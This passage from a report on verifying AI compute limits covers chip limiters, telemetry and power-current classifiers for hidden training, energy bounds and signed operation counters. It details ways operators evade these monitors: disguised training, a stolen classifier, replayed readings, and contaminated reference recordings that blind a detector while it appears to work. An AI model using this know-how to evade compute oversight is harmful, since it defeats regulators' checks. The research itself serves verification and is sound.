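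None of these controls detects what a chip is running, so the design relies on a separate trigger, such as a classifier on the chip or a signed command from a trusted authority, much as a licence system could stop a chip altogether. The work in question, and roughly what form it takes, must be identified before the trigger is sent. In tests with different batch sizes, the best control switched from L2 delay to the prefill controls somewhere between 512 and 1,024 matrix rows. The prefill controls might also slow training, which relies on large matrix multiplications too, but the simulations did not include training.

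Another approach is to build the limit into the chip permanently. *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions* (Ning and Wentzlaff, 2025) examines how export rules could lead to gaming chips that are poor at AI. Rules that limit only a chip's theoretical speed leave a wide range of possible performance on real programs. Adding limits on other design features narrowed that range by a factor of up to 42.4. Such a chip needs no detector or trigger, but regulators must know years in advance which features AI programs will depend on and games will not. The restriction also affects a student's small model as much as a frontier one.

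### What false alarms cost

A limiter that reacts to a pattern can also slow permitted work with a similar pattern. Suppose that it wrongly slows a fraction f of permitted work, leaving it with a fraction p of its normal speed. Compared with no limiter, the average time that permitted work takes is then

1 + f × (1/p − 1)

A false alarm rate of 1% would increase the average running time by 1% with Nvidia's 50% cut, and by 4% with an 80% cut. The delays would be uneven, because a detector that mistakes a program for mining will probably do so every time. Most users would notice nothing, but a few would find that their work always took twice as long with the 50% cut, or five times as long with the 80% cut.

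PCWorld expected Nvidia's limiter to have no effect on games, which are easy to tell from mining. The limiter was more likely to wrongly slow programs that make scattered reads from a large table, such as some database searches and some of the gene sequencing that Nvidia lists among the uses of its cards. Nvidia's two announcements give no false alarm rate for such programs. Anyone affected could have bought an RTX 3090 instead, which had no limiter.

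Ma and Forzani limit the harm from false alarms in a different way, by choosing controls that have little effect on other work even when they are on. They tested the controls on six sample programs from scientific computing, graphics and format conversion. The three L2 controls slowed these programs far less than they slowed the language models. The shared-memory control also slowed one of the six, a physics simulation called FDTD3d that uses shared memory heavily. Switching off some of the chip's cores, the simplest alternative, slowed nearly everything. Six programs are a small sample, but the results suggest that a false alarm need not slow users much if their work is unlike AI.

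Users running permitted AI work would get no such protection. The simulations covered three language models, ranging in size from Mixtral (about 47 billion parameters) to DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion). The matrix multiplications that take up most of the running time slowed by nearly the same proportion in all three.

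## Recognising training from a chip's own counters

AI training has no fixed algorithm like the one Nvidia's mining limiter recognised, but every training job repeats a cycle of forward pass, backward pass and update, which affects the chip's power draw and memory use. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (June 2026), Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Tajdari, of the University of Virginia, tested whether these effects are enough to recognise training. They built a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones, and then spent five rounds trying to defeat it.

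### Nine readings, once a second

Nvidia's management library, NVML, provides readings of a chip's condition. Rahman and Tajdari collected nine of them once a second: how busy the processor is, how busy the memory is, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent and received over the link to the host. Collecting these readings doesn't measurably slow the chip, and none of them contains a model's weights or data. Profiling tools can record the chip's work in far more detail, but one earlier method using them made programs take 13 to 54 times as long.

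The recordings cover 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-centre chip.

| Kind of work | Runs | What it included |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 446 | Image and language models, some split over several chips |
| Disguised training | 421 | 20 families of disguise |
| Inference | 352 | Mostly language models, up to 671 billion parameters |
| Other work | 185 | Scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, rendering, idle chips |

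Altogether the runs took about 65 hours, so the average run lasted less than three minutes.

The software cuts each recording into overlapping windows of 30 seconds and calculates 166 numbers for each window. These include the average power draw, how much the power draw varies, and how closely it resembles the power draw 5 or 10 seconds earlier. The classifier is a random forest, a collection of 400 decision trees. Each tree puts a window through a series of yes-or-no tests learned from a random sample of the examples. Combining the trees' results gives a probability that the chip is training.

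A simpler rule based only on arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it fetches from memory, would mistake some other work for training. Training usually has a high intensity, but when Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 configurations of other AI work on an H100, 101 fell within the range for training. The closest match was prefill, in which a language model processes its prompt. The classifier therefore also needs to use changes in the readings over time.

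On runs it had not seen, the classifier labelled 98.2% of windows correctly. It recognised 98.9% of training windows (its recall) and mislabelled 3.06% of other windows as training (its false positive rate). Shortening the windows to five seconds barely changed its accuracy.

The classifier also worked on unfamiliar chips. Rahman and Tajdari left each of nine chip models out of the examples in turn and tested the classifier on it, and accuracy was always at least 99.4%. They did not hold back the programs, so the classifier may already have seen the same ones on the other eight models. High accuracy also depended on having examples from a range of chips. Classifiers that learned from a single consumer chip were often less than 50% accurate on data-centre chips.

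*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, another study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, used a different method. Its verifier used only power readings from one chip training models of the Llama family as examples, and measured how far other recordings were from them. Training runs of Qwen, another family of language models, were close. Inference was further away, but so was training of ResNet-50, an image model. Training of BERT, an older language model, was near the boundary. The verifier therefore measures how closely a recording resembles the training of current language models, and it might not recognise the training of a new kind of model. But it doesn't need examples of all the permitted work a chip might do.

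### Detection of disguised training

In each of the five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari first acted as a developer, devising new ways to disguise training, and then as a regulator, retraining the classifier on those disguises. In the fifth round, the developer could study the classifier's internal workings. The table shows the share of disguised training that the classifier detected at three stages. Each range runs from the most successful disguise to the least successful.

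| Round | Before retraining | After retraining on every disguise | After retraining, with the tested disguise left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–96% | 100% | 59–100% |
| 2 | 20–95% | 100% | 80–100% |
| 3 | 48–57% | 100% | 87–100% |
| 4, one chip | 83–100% | 100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several chips | 71–100% | 100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5, classifier known | 6–100% | 100% | 43–87% |

The perfect scores show only that the classifier recognises disguises it has already learned. A regulator cannot collect every possible disguise in advance, so the last column is more informative. The average there is 92.2%, or 95.2% without the fifth round. But an operator trying to hide training would choose the disguise that worked best, so the low end of each range is a better guide to what a regulator would face.

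Even the last column may be optimistic. When Rahman and Tajdari left out one disguise, the classifier still learned from the others in the same round, some of which relied on related ideas. A regulator facing a disguise based on an entirely new idea would be closer to the first column, where detection fell as low as 6%.

The paper describes the fifth round as a disaster scenario, in which a developer has infiltrated the regulator and stolen the classifier. Under an agreement between states, such access to the classifier might be normal, because each state would probably want to inspect any monitoring software before allowing it on its own chips. A classifier installed in many data centres would also be hard to keep secret.

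The multi-chip results are the most encouraging for enforcing a threshold, because frontier training always uses many chips. The classifier detected at least 99.6% of the training in every multi-chip family of disguises that it had not seen. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this to the regular traffic between chips during training, which gives a developer more to disguise. Their nine readings don't include traffic on NVLink, the direct connection between chips in a server, so the classifier presumably detected its effects on other readings. This result comes from only four families, on servers with at most eight chips.

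### Energy per token and energy per hour

Rahman and Tajdari argue that a physical limit favours the regulator. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so training takes about three times as many operations per token as inference, and they conclude that it uses three times as much energy. A developer can move this energy use around but cannot avoid it without giving up the weight updates.

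The argument holds for a fixed number of tokens, but a chip's power reading measures energy per second. Suppose a chip performs 400 trillion operations a second on a model with 20 billion parameters. It processes about 3,300 tokens a second when training the model and 10,000 when only reading prompts. In either case, it performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour. Inference uses a third of the energy per token but processes three times as many tokens, so the hourly energy totals are about the same.

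Measurements of training support the assumption that power follows the speed of the arithmetic. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) analysed nearly 3,000 training runs on six Nvidia and AMD chips. When arithmetic rather than memory limited speed, power rose linearly with the fraction of the chip's peak speed that a run achieved. This relationship differed between chips, number formats and batch sizes. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) explain in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that the energy an operation uses also depends on the number format, the values being multiplied, where the chip stores them and the chip's supply voltage, all of which the operator controls. So the ratio of three, though a good estimate for operations, is only a rough one for energy.

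Rahman and Tajdari cite measurements from Microsoft's data centres showing that inference often draws less power than training. Generating text one token at a time leaves much of the chip idle while it fetches data from memory, and a public service has quiet periods. A classifier can use these differences, but they depend on how companies run inference. A service that processed long documents all day could keep its chips about as busy as training does.

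A verifier could use the gap per token if it knew how many tokens a chip had processed. If the chip then used three times as much energy as its declared inference required, that would be strong evidence of training. But none of the nine readings counts tokens, so the host's software would have to supply the number.

The version of the classifier designed for deployment relies very little on the energy gap. It first separates AI from other work, then training from inference. For the second step, Rahman and Tajdari removed the absolute levels of power, memory use and clock speed, partly because an operator could imitate the levels of another chip. That step now relies mainly on the shape and rhythm of the readings. Training tends to have a regular rhythm because it repeats the same step, but no physical law determines how that rhythm looks in readings taken once a second.

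### Whether the verifier can trust the readings

All of these results assume that the readings are genuine. There is good evidence that they are accurate when nobody tampers with them. Rahman and Tajdari compared one desktop chip's power readings with those of a meter at the wall socket, and for ordinary programs the two rose almost watt for watt. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* reports an even closer match on two other chips.

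An operator who controls the host can falsify telemetry, so Rahman and Tajdari list three protections a working system would need. First, the monitoring software must read the counters by a route the operator cannot alter. Second, the chip must sign the readings together with fresh random numbers, as in attestation. Third, the chip must check the monitoring software when it starts, because otherwise an operator could install a classifier that labels everything as inference. Kimpson and colleagues state that tamper-resistant routes for reading the counters, and attested firmware to monitor them, do not yet exist.

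These protections are less urgent in a rented data centre, where the cloud company can collect the readings itself. Rahman and Tajdari assume a tenant who controls its own programs but not the host's operating system. Where tenants install their own operating systems, the cloud company would need another way to read the counters.

In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) assume the opposite, that neither the host nor the chip is trustworthy. They give the chip problems to solve and time its answers, without using the counters. The answers take longer if the chip is busy with other work. Three of their tests use calculations that occupy different parts of the chip, such as the circuits for matrix multiplication.

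In the fourth test, which concerns memory, the verifier fills 60 of an H100's 80 gigabytes with random data. At unpredictable moments it sends a fresh random number and asks for a result that the chip can compute only by reading the stored data. If the operator has moved the data to the host's memory to make room for something else, the answer arrives more than 350 milliseconds late. When Monfared and colleagues ran a 72-billion-parameter model on the same chip, the model pushed part of the data out of memory and the delay was obvious.

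Such a test shows that a chip is busy or that its memory is full, but not whether the work is training. Monfared and colleagues tried it only alongside inference, and they leave measuring its false alarm and miss rates to later work. The memory test also takes up most of the memory that permitted work would need, so it seems best suited to chips that an operator has declared idle. Based on the two studies, a verifier can choose between detailed readings that require trusted hardware and a much cruder signal that does not.

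### False alarms when training is rare

Even with a false positive rate of 3.06%, most alarms can be false if few of the chips a regulator checks are training. Suppose the regulator makes 100,000 checks, and in 1% of them, or 1,000, the chip is training. The classifier flags 989 of these and misses 11. It also flags 3.06% of the other 99,000, which is 3,029 false alarms, so only about a quarter of the 4,018 alarms are correct.

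In general, if b is the share of checks that involve training, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

share of alarms that are correct = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

| Share of checks involving training | Correct alarms per 100,000 checks | False alarms per 100,000 checks | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49,450 | 1,530 | 97% |
| 10% | 9,890 | 2,754 | 78% |
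| 1% | 989 | 3,029 | 25% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 3,057 | 3% |

Rahman and Tajdari report that 97.4% of their classifier's alarms were correct. Training made up 62% of their runs, so this figure belongs with the top row of the table. It would also be about right for a data centre used mainly for training, but there the regulator already knows what the chips are doing. A classifier is most useful where the operator has declared that it does no training. If most such declarations are true, training is rare and most alarms are false.

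Continuous monitoring in 30-second windows would check each chip 2,880 times a day. If the chip did only permitted work, about 88 of those checks would raise false alarms. A data centre with 10,000 such chips would produce about 880,000 false alarms a day.

Waiting for several suspicious windows before raising an alarm would filter out brief errors but probably leave persistent ones. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), a study of external power measurement, uses a rule that raises an alarm only when a detector flags three out of five consecutive windows. If errors were independent, applying that rule to each group of five windows would reduce the data centre's daily total of false alarms from 880,000 to about 1,600. But errors are unlikely to be independent, because a permitted program with the rhythm of training will probably have it in every window.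 An average false positive rate doesn't show how many errors are brief and how many are persistent.

The regulator could instead demand a higher probability before raising an alarm. Rahman and Tajdari note that this can be done without retraining the classifier. It would reduce false alarms, but the classifier would miss more training, probably starting with disguised training.

Many of the correct alarms would come from training runs too small to reach a compute threshold. Universities and small companies train models too, and the classifier labels a student's project the same way as a frontier run. If each check covers a separate job, most of the 989 correct alarms are likely to come from small runs, because most training jobs are small. If the regulator instead picks chips at random, a frontier run will turn up more often because it uses so many chips. It will then produce thousands of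 separate alarms, and nothing in them shows that they come from the same run.

### What the experiments left out

Rahman and Tajdari tested configurations no larger than a single server with eight chips, and the largest model they trained had 70 billion parameters. Frontier runs use thousands of servers, which exchange data over a different kind of network. Rahman and Tajdari expect training at that scale to remain distinctive because it needs so much communication, but they have not measured it.

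All the chips were Nvidia models released since 2020, so the results don't cover Google's or Huawei's chips. The disguises were all written in PyTorch, a standard programming framework, and a developer who wrote lower-level code would have more control over the chip's behaviour. The permitted workloads didn't include inference services with many simultaneous users, which are one of the most common uses of data-centre chips. The false positive rate for such a service could therefore be higher or lower than 3.06%.

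The more basic limit is that the classifier only detects whether a chip is training, which covers most of the first of the four facts. It doesn't count operations, identify the other chips in the run or show what training the model had before. Rahman and Tajdari see it as one part of a larger system, in which cloud companies would use its results to notice developers who split training among several providers.

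### Reinforcement learning

During reinforcement learning, it is unclear even whether a chip is training. The model generates many answers, called rollouts, before each update to its weights. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that pre-training has no comparable stage, because it uses a fixed collection of data. In reinforcement learning, the model has to keep producing new data as it changes.

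Generating rollouts is inference, and developers often run it with the same software that serves their customers. Rollouts can take up most of the training time. In *ROSE*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8 and 32 billion parameters to carry out tasks in several steps, and rollouts took more than 70% of the total time. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that rollouts used 70% of computing resources when answers could be up to 16,000 tokens long. But *What Broke & Why* (2026) found that the update usually takes about as long as the rollouts.

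Rollouts account for a smaller share of the operations than of the time. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes six. If the developer uses every answer once, rollouts make up a quarter of the operations, but they are slow because the chip repeatedly waits for data from memory. Rollouts make up a larger share of the operations when some answers are discarded. Gao and colleagues recorded a training step that generated 5.7 times the planned number of answers. If the update used only the planned number, about two-thirds of that step's operations went into rollouts. Under the European guidance, the operations used to generate discarded answers also count toward the model's total.

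A monitor's readings would depend on how the developer schedules the work. In the simplest arrangement, all the chips generate answers, then all update the weights. According to *SortedRL*, one round of generating answers takes 15 to 20 minutes for a leading 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. A classifier with 30-second windows would therefore record at least 30 consecutive windows of inference before the update began. Even if it labelled every window correctly, a regulator who checked during that time would wrongly conclude that the chip was not being used for training.

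Many developers now divide the two stages between separate groups of chips, so that neither group has to wait for the other. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a system for this kind of training, requires separate groups for the stages to run continuously. In an experiment in *OrchestrRL* (2026), 32 chips updated the model and 40 generated answers. The developers of *Qwen-CUA* (2026), a model that operates a computer through its screen, used 512 H200 chips for about five days, half of them only for generation. A monitor on any of those 256 chips would correctly report inference for the whole period. A regulator who counted only the chips classified as training would miss about 30,700 of the run's 61,400 chip-hours.

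The two groups may not use the same type of chip. *RollArt* (2025) places the updates on H800s, which are fast at arithmetic, and the rollouts on H20s, which have fast memory. Gao and colleagues run rollouts on chips that are serving customers at the same time, because those chips would otherwise be idle for much of the day. *CTRL* (2026) describes generating and updating on the same chip at once, in which case neither label is right. Developers adopt these arrangements to finish sooner or to waste less of their hardware, not to disguise what they are running.

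Rahman and Tajdari's experiments included four groups of ordinary training but no reinforcement learning, so their error rates don't show how the classifier would label it. The reinforcement learning tasks that Gao and colleagues studied could be especially hard to classify, because 77% to 86% of all tokens were results of the model's previous actions, which it had to read. This reading is prefill work, whose arithmetic intensity comes closest to that of training.

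Rollout chips regularly receive new weights, which helps distinguish them from ordinary inference chips, since a model that serves customers may keep the same weights for weeks. Readings taken once a second could easily miss the transfer, because *What Broke & Why* measured 27 gigabytes moving over NVLink in 0.019 seconds. Gao and colleagues found that a transfer between separate clusters could take up to 145 seconds, long enough for network equipment to record it easily. The record would also show which machines sent the weights, linking the chips that generate answers to the chips used to train on them.

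## Recognising training from a chip's power supply

The classifier in the previous section fails if the operator falsifies the chip's readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that an operator could replay readings from permitted work while the chip trains a model.

The current that flows into a chip is harder to fake. Computing takes energy, which arrives through a cable, and an inspector can measure the current by clamping a sensor around that cable, without relying on the operator's software. The changing current is a physical side channel, an unintended effect of computing that carries information about the work, as heat, sound and magnetic fields also do. Attackers have used side channels to recover the design of neural networks, and security researchers have used them to find hidden cryptocurrency mining.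 *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts external sensors among six largely independent ways of checking such an agreement. Inspectors could add the sensors to chips already in use and choose a sensor design and supplier they trust, which is much harder to do with the chip itself.

### One chip and one probe

Gargiulo and Kulp closed a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop, around the cable that powered a single H200 NVL, an Nvidia data-centre card. A changing current produces a changing magnetic field, which induces a voltage in the loop. A steady current induces none, so the coil picks up fluctuations, from 34 hertz (cycles per second) to 30 megahertz, but not average power. The instrument took about 10 million readings a second, compared with one a second from the built-in counters in the previous section.

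The 930 five-second recordings covered 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 kinds of non-AI work, including sorting, Fourier transforms and an idle chip.

| Kind of work | Recordings |
|---|---|
| Inference | 170 |
| Training all of a model's weights | 170 |
| Training a small set of added weights (low-rank adaptation) | 170 |
| Training with several batches per update | 170 |
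| Non-AI work | 250 |

The classifier is a two-stage random forest, like the one in the previous section. Most of its 30 inputs describe how the signal is spread across frequencies, and none depends on the absolute size of the current. Gargiulo and Kulp always tested the classifier on models that were not in the examples it learned from. The classifier put 97% of recordings in the right class, whereas labelling every recording as training would have been right 55% of the time.

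They also report an F1 score, which combines two kinds of error. If P is the share of recordings labelled as a class that really belong to it, and R is the share of that class that the classifier finds, then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The average over the three classes was 0.955. Each class has equal weight, so poor results on inference would lower the average substantially despite the large number of training recordings.

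All the inference recordings were of prefill, the phase most like training. This made the test harder in one respect, but the classifier was given no recordings of a chip generating text. Every training recording also contained at least one complete weight update, which might not be true of recordings from a frontier run. Steps in the Llama 3.1 run described earlier took roughly 6 to 11 seconds, so many five-second recordings of that run would contain no update. Longer recordings would solve this.

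### Why the weight update stands out

The forward and backward passes of training consist mainly of large matrix multiplications, which keep the chip's arithmetic circuits busy. Each training step ends with an optimiser update, which adjusts the weights and has no equivalent in inference. For each weight, the chip fetches the current value, the gradient and usually some running averages, performs a few operations and writes the results back. Memory speed limits this phase, so the arithmetic circuits are mostly idle and the current dips briefly.

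These changes are slow by a chip's standards. One of the models, Qwen3-14B, took 1.24 seconds to process two batches and update its weights. The forward pass is about a third of the work on each batch, or 0.2 seconds, and the model has 40 layers, so each layer takes about 5 milliseconds. A pattern that repeats every t seconds has a frequency of 1/t hertz, so the layers repeat at about 200 hertz. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the phases of training differ most clearly below 200 hertz.

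Frequencies above 20 kilohertz held less than 1.5% of the signal's power in every phase. A cycle at 20 kilohertz lasts 50 microseconds, which is less time than most of the large multiplications in these models take. The card's voltage regulators and capacitors probably also smooth out faster changes before they reach the cable. A much slower instrument would therefore do nearly as well. With only 38,000 readings a second, the classifier was right 94.6% of the time.

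### Detection of four disguises

Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of disguised training, 170 for each of four disguises, labelled A to D here. The table shows the share that the classifier recognised as training, with 95% intervals that reflect differences between the 17 models.

| Disguise | No disguises among the examples | The other three disguises among the examples |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% |
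| B | 74–92% | 100% |
| C | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| D | 30–74% | 48–88% |
| D, with an extra test | 90–100% | 98–100% |

The extra test looks for the weight update directly. It measures the deepest dip in the recording:

depth = 1 − (lowest average over 20 milliseconds) / (median level)

The dip's depth is close to 0 during forward and backward passes, and its median for disguise D was about 0.68. If the dip is deep enough and most of its signal lies below 10 kilohertz, the test changes the label from inference to training. The frequency condition excludes moments when the chip is idle.

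Gargiulo and Kulp set the required depth so that the test would not relabel any of their genuine inference or non-AI recordings. When they set the depth on some recordings and checked it on others, the test did add false alarms. They had also designed the test to catch disguise D, so for a disguise they had not thought of, the 48–88% result without the test is a better guide than the 98–100% result with it.

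Gargiulo and Kulp suggest that faster readings make workloads harder to disguise, since the hardest comparable disguise in Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry study escaped detection more often. But the two results are hard to compare, because Rahman and Tajdari's disguise came from a developer who had studied the classifier and Gargiulo and Kulp's did not.

### Checking work against a declaration

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose using such signals to check whether chips are running the work that was declared, rather than to recognise training. Inspectors would have temporary access to an operator's code, confirm that the chips were running permitted work, and record the signals this work produced. Later they would monitor the chips without seeing the code, and ask to see it again if the signals changed.

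Kimpson tested this in November 2026, also with a Rogowski coil on one H200 NVL. He recorded 23.4 hours of current over several days, at about 200,000 readings a second, while the chip ran a small language model with 168 million parameters. The declared work was generating text, reading prompts and idling.

His detector is an isolation forest that learns only from declared work, with no examples of training. It builds 500 trees, each of which divides the examples at random until they are separate. An unusual five-second window tends to be separated after a few divisions, which gives it a high score. Kimpson set the alarm threshold at the score that 5% of windows exceeded in recordings of generation and idling from another day.

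The detector nevertheless flagged at least 99.9% of windows that contained training, including training under five disguises. It wrongly flagged 0.6% of text generation and 0.1% of idling on the test day. But none of the disguises was adapted to the detector, and they did not include disguise D from the earlier study. Kimpson also measured most of these detection rates on recordings from the days when he developed the method.

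The test day contained 188 complete episodes of training hidden among inference, lasting between 5 seconds and 4 minutes. Kimpson ran the detector continuously, with the three-out-of-five alarm rule from the previous section and a new window starting every second. An alarm was on during every episode or within five seconds of its end. For 47 episodes, the alarm was already on at the start. For the rest, it came on after a median delay of three seconds.

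The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, and the chip was idle at the time. Less than half an hour was spent generating text, and none was spent reading prompts. With so little data, the actual rate of false alarms during generation could be as high as 6.3 an hour. Even the idle rate could burden inspectors at scale. If 10,000 idle chips each raised one alarm every 8.35 hours, inspectors would receive about 1,200 an hour.

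An operator's declaration of what a chip runs helps inspectors interpret its current, because heavy arithmetic could be either training or the reading of long prompts. If the operator has declared that the chip only generates text, either one would depart from the declaration, and inspectors can ask about it. If the operator has also declared prompt reading, inspectors can compare the current with a recording of the same chip doing that work.

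Kimpson showed the difference by building classifiers from Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings and applying them to his own. The classifier whose data included their disguised runs labelled all of his prompt reading as training. The one without them mislabelled only 2.4% of it, but missed one of his disguised runs completely. His own detector flagged 1 of 170 prompt-reading windows, but it had been trained on those same windows.

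The new question gets a less specific answer. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the chip did undeclared work unrelated to AI. It also flagged a training program that discarded every weight update and so trained nothing. He compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an inquiry and may have an innocent explanation. For a compute threshold, the inquiry would still have to establish the four facts.

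### Errors in the reference recordings

The recordings of declared work are the weak point of this approach. Some errors in them are easy to notice. When Kimpson left idling out of the reference, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time, so inspectors would soon have noticed the omission.

Other errors in the reference give no visible sign. The reference consists of the examples the detector learns from and separate recordings used to set its threshold. When idling was missing from the examples but present in the threshold recordings, its high scores pushed the threshold up. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms, so it would have appeared to work perfectly.

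Including training in the reference has the same effect. When Kimpson added 18 windows of ordinary training to the 340 that set the threshold, detection of one disguised run fell to zero. Inspectors therefore need to be certain that the chip does only declared work while they record it, which is difficult if the operator controls the software. Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors may struggle to confirm that the code they are shown is what is running.

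Inspectors can test a monitor by running known training on the chip. This would have exposed the monitor with the missing idle examples, which flagged 0.17% of such training instead of 100%. But the monitor with 18 training windows in its threshold recordings would have passed, because it still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training while missing the disguised run. The test therefore has to include training that closely resembles the declared work.

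The reference also has to cover several days, because references taken from about four minutes of text generation flagged 29% of generation on other days. An operator serving many models would have to record each kind of work, and record it again after major changes.

### Checking the amount of work

If the operator declares how many operations a chip performed, the verifier can compare this with the energy it used. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues calculate how much extra work could escape such a comparison. Suppose that the chip really performed the D declared operations, each costing between r_low and r_high in energy. Let U be the uncertainty about energy used for anything other than computing, and r_hidden the least that a hidden operation could cost. Then

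hidden operations ≤ ((r_high − r_low) × D + U) / r_hidden

The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free. On an A100, each declared 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), the chip's other power use was uncertain by 41 watts, and the most efficient hidden operation used 0.51 picojoules. The limit on hidden work is highest when declared work fills 42% of the chip's capacity. It is then 1.16 times what the chip could do at full speed in the declared number format, which is possible because the chip is faster in some other formats.

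Perhaps no real program can reach this ceiling. In actual runs, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity without using more energy than the declaration allowed. If the verifier can repeat the declared work on its own hardware and knows the clock speed of the operator's chip, the ceiling falls to about 0.34. Further assumptions about the hidden work and the chip's idle power reduce it to 0.059.

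Even that is a lot of computation across a data centre. If the same ceiling applied to each of 100,000 A100s, the operator could hide as much work as 5,900 of them do at full speed. Over 100 days, the hidden work would total 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold.

### From one chip to a data centre

Monitoring the run described earlier with one probe per chip would take 28,936 probes. At two bytes per reading and 10 million readings a second, they would produce about 580 gigabytes of data every second. At 38,000 readings a second, they would produce 2.2 gigabytes. Baker and colleagues estimate that covering every data-centre chip would take millions of devices, but note that one sensor per server rack could be enough for a verifier that accepts larger errors.

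Attaching the probes may also be harder than in the experiments. The H200 NVL is a card with its own power cable, but Kimpson's probe still missed the current that enters through the card's slot. In many larger servers, several chips share a board and have no separate cables to clamp.

A sensor on a shared supply measures the sum of many chips' currents. If the currents of N chips fluctuate by the same amount but at unrelated times, most of the changes cancel, and the total fluctuates about √N times as much as one chip's current. If they rise and fall together, the total fluctuates N times as much. For 72 chips, the factors are about 8.5 and 72. A shared sensor could therefore easily miss training on one chip, but a large run whose chips work in step would stand out. Scher and Thiergart cite Meta's report that training Llama 3.1 made the data centre's power use jump by tens of megawatts.

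Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter for a whole facility. They looked for the pause in each step when chips exchange gradients and power drops by around 30%, rather than for the weight update. In their model, this pause comes about once a second. The timing of these pauses drifts as chips heat up or slow down, so their detector tracks it over time. It detected at least 96% of five-minute windows of undisguised training, with a false alarm rate of 1%.

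The power meter could be simple, but it had to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. If power draw rises and falls once a second, averaging over a full second hides the pattern, because every reading covers both the high and the low part of the cycle. The most successful disguise evaded detection in 73% of five-minute windows, but over a full day the detector still caught 87% of the runs that used it.

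All of these results come from simulations. The training model rests on published measurements, but Kimpson, Baker and Graham devised the inference model themselves and have not checked it against real recordings. Some permitted work, such as processing documents in large batches, could have a similar rhythm and set off the detector. A facility that is allowed to run small training jobs is even harder to monitor, because the detector cannot measure how large a run is. Equipment that smooths a data centre's power use, which grid operators already have reason to want, could also remove the rhythm before it reached the meter, unless the meter sat between that equipment and the chips.

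Further away, the electricity company's meter shows little more than the site's total power draw. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that a facility with 10,000 H100-class chips draws about 10 megawatts, and notes that a load of this size does not show that a site is used for AI.

Wherever the sensors are, the verifier has to know that nobody has moved them, fed them a false signal or connected chips to a power supply the sensors do not cover. Gargiulo and Kulp expect this to require tamper-resistant equipment and probably continuous monitoring on site. The operator is also concerned that side channels can reveal details of a model, so Baker and colleagues want both sides to vet the sensors and restrict what the sensors can transmit.

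The verifier would also have to compare recordings from different chips to identify which ones belong to the same run. Chips that average their gradients at every step wait for the slowest one, so their pauses should stay aligned for as long as the run lasts. The pauses of two separate runs would drift out of alignment. If one run's steps took 5.00 seconds and the other's took 5.01, they would be a whole step apart after about 42 minutes. A verifier could in principle sort chips into groups this way if the sensors' clocks agreed to within a few milliseconds, though records of network traffic would show the connections more directly.

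The two experiments on real chips each used only one chip, so neither tested such matching. Matching would fail for the reinforcement learning systems described earlier, because their two groups of chips do not wait for each other. It also could not reveal chips in another building that had no sensors, even if they were training the same model.

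## Chips that count operations, need a licence or report their location

A counter inside a chip can directly record how much the chip has computed, which outside sensors can only estimate. That record would supply the second of the four facts. Several proposals would also make the chip stop when its count reaches a limit. American lawmakers and Nvidia have so far concentrated on the simpler task of getting chips to report their location.

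### A meter that signs its count

An operator could not alter a secure meter's readings, unlike those of the H100's existing counters. The table lists what such a meter could count. O'Gara and colleagues take the list from *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a 2024 working paper by Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute.

| What the meter counts | What it indicates |
|---|---|
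| Use of the floating-point circuits | High-accuracy matrix multiplication |
| Use of the integer circuits | High-speed matrix multiplication |
| Data moved to and from memory | Weights, intermediate results and training data |
| Data sent over links between chips | Training or inference spread over several chips |
| Data sent over the link to the host | Saved checkpoints, distributed training, training data |
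| Energy or clock cycles | How heavily the operator uses the chip |

A meter for compute thresholds needs the first two rows. It has to include the integer circuits because California and New York also count integer operations. It also has to convert each use of a circuit into the right number of operations, since one instruction to a chip's matrix circuits can trigger thousands of multiplications and additions.

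The chip can include its count so far in a signed attestation report. For example, if it sends a report each month, the verifier can subtract last month's count to find how many operations the chip has run since. This works only if the count never falls, so the chip has to keep it in memory that survives a power cut and that the operator cannot rewrite.

The signature shows which chip sent the count, but not whether the meter was accurate. Someone who tampers with the wires leading to the meter could make the chip sign too low a count. A second meter that measures energy use helps detect this. If a chip reports very few operations but heavy energy use over a month, one of the two readings is probably wrong.

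### Four explanations for one total

Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips and sends the verifier 100,000 accurate, signed counts for one month. They add up to 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations. The same counts could come from very different uses of the chips:

| What the chips did | Largest model trained (FLOP) | Thresholds crossed |
|---|---|---|
| One training run | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | European and Californian |
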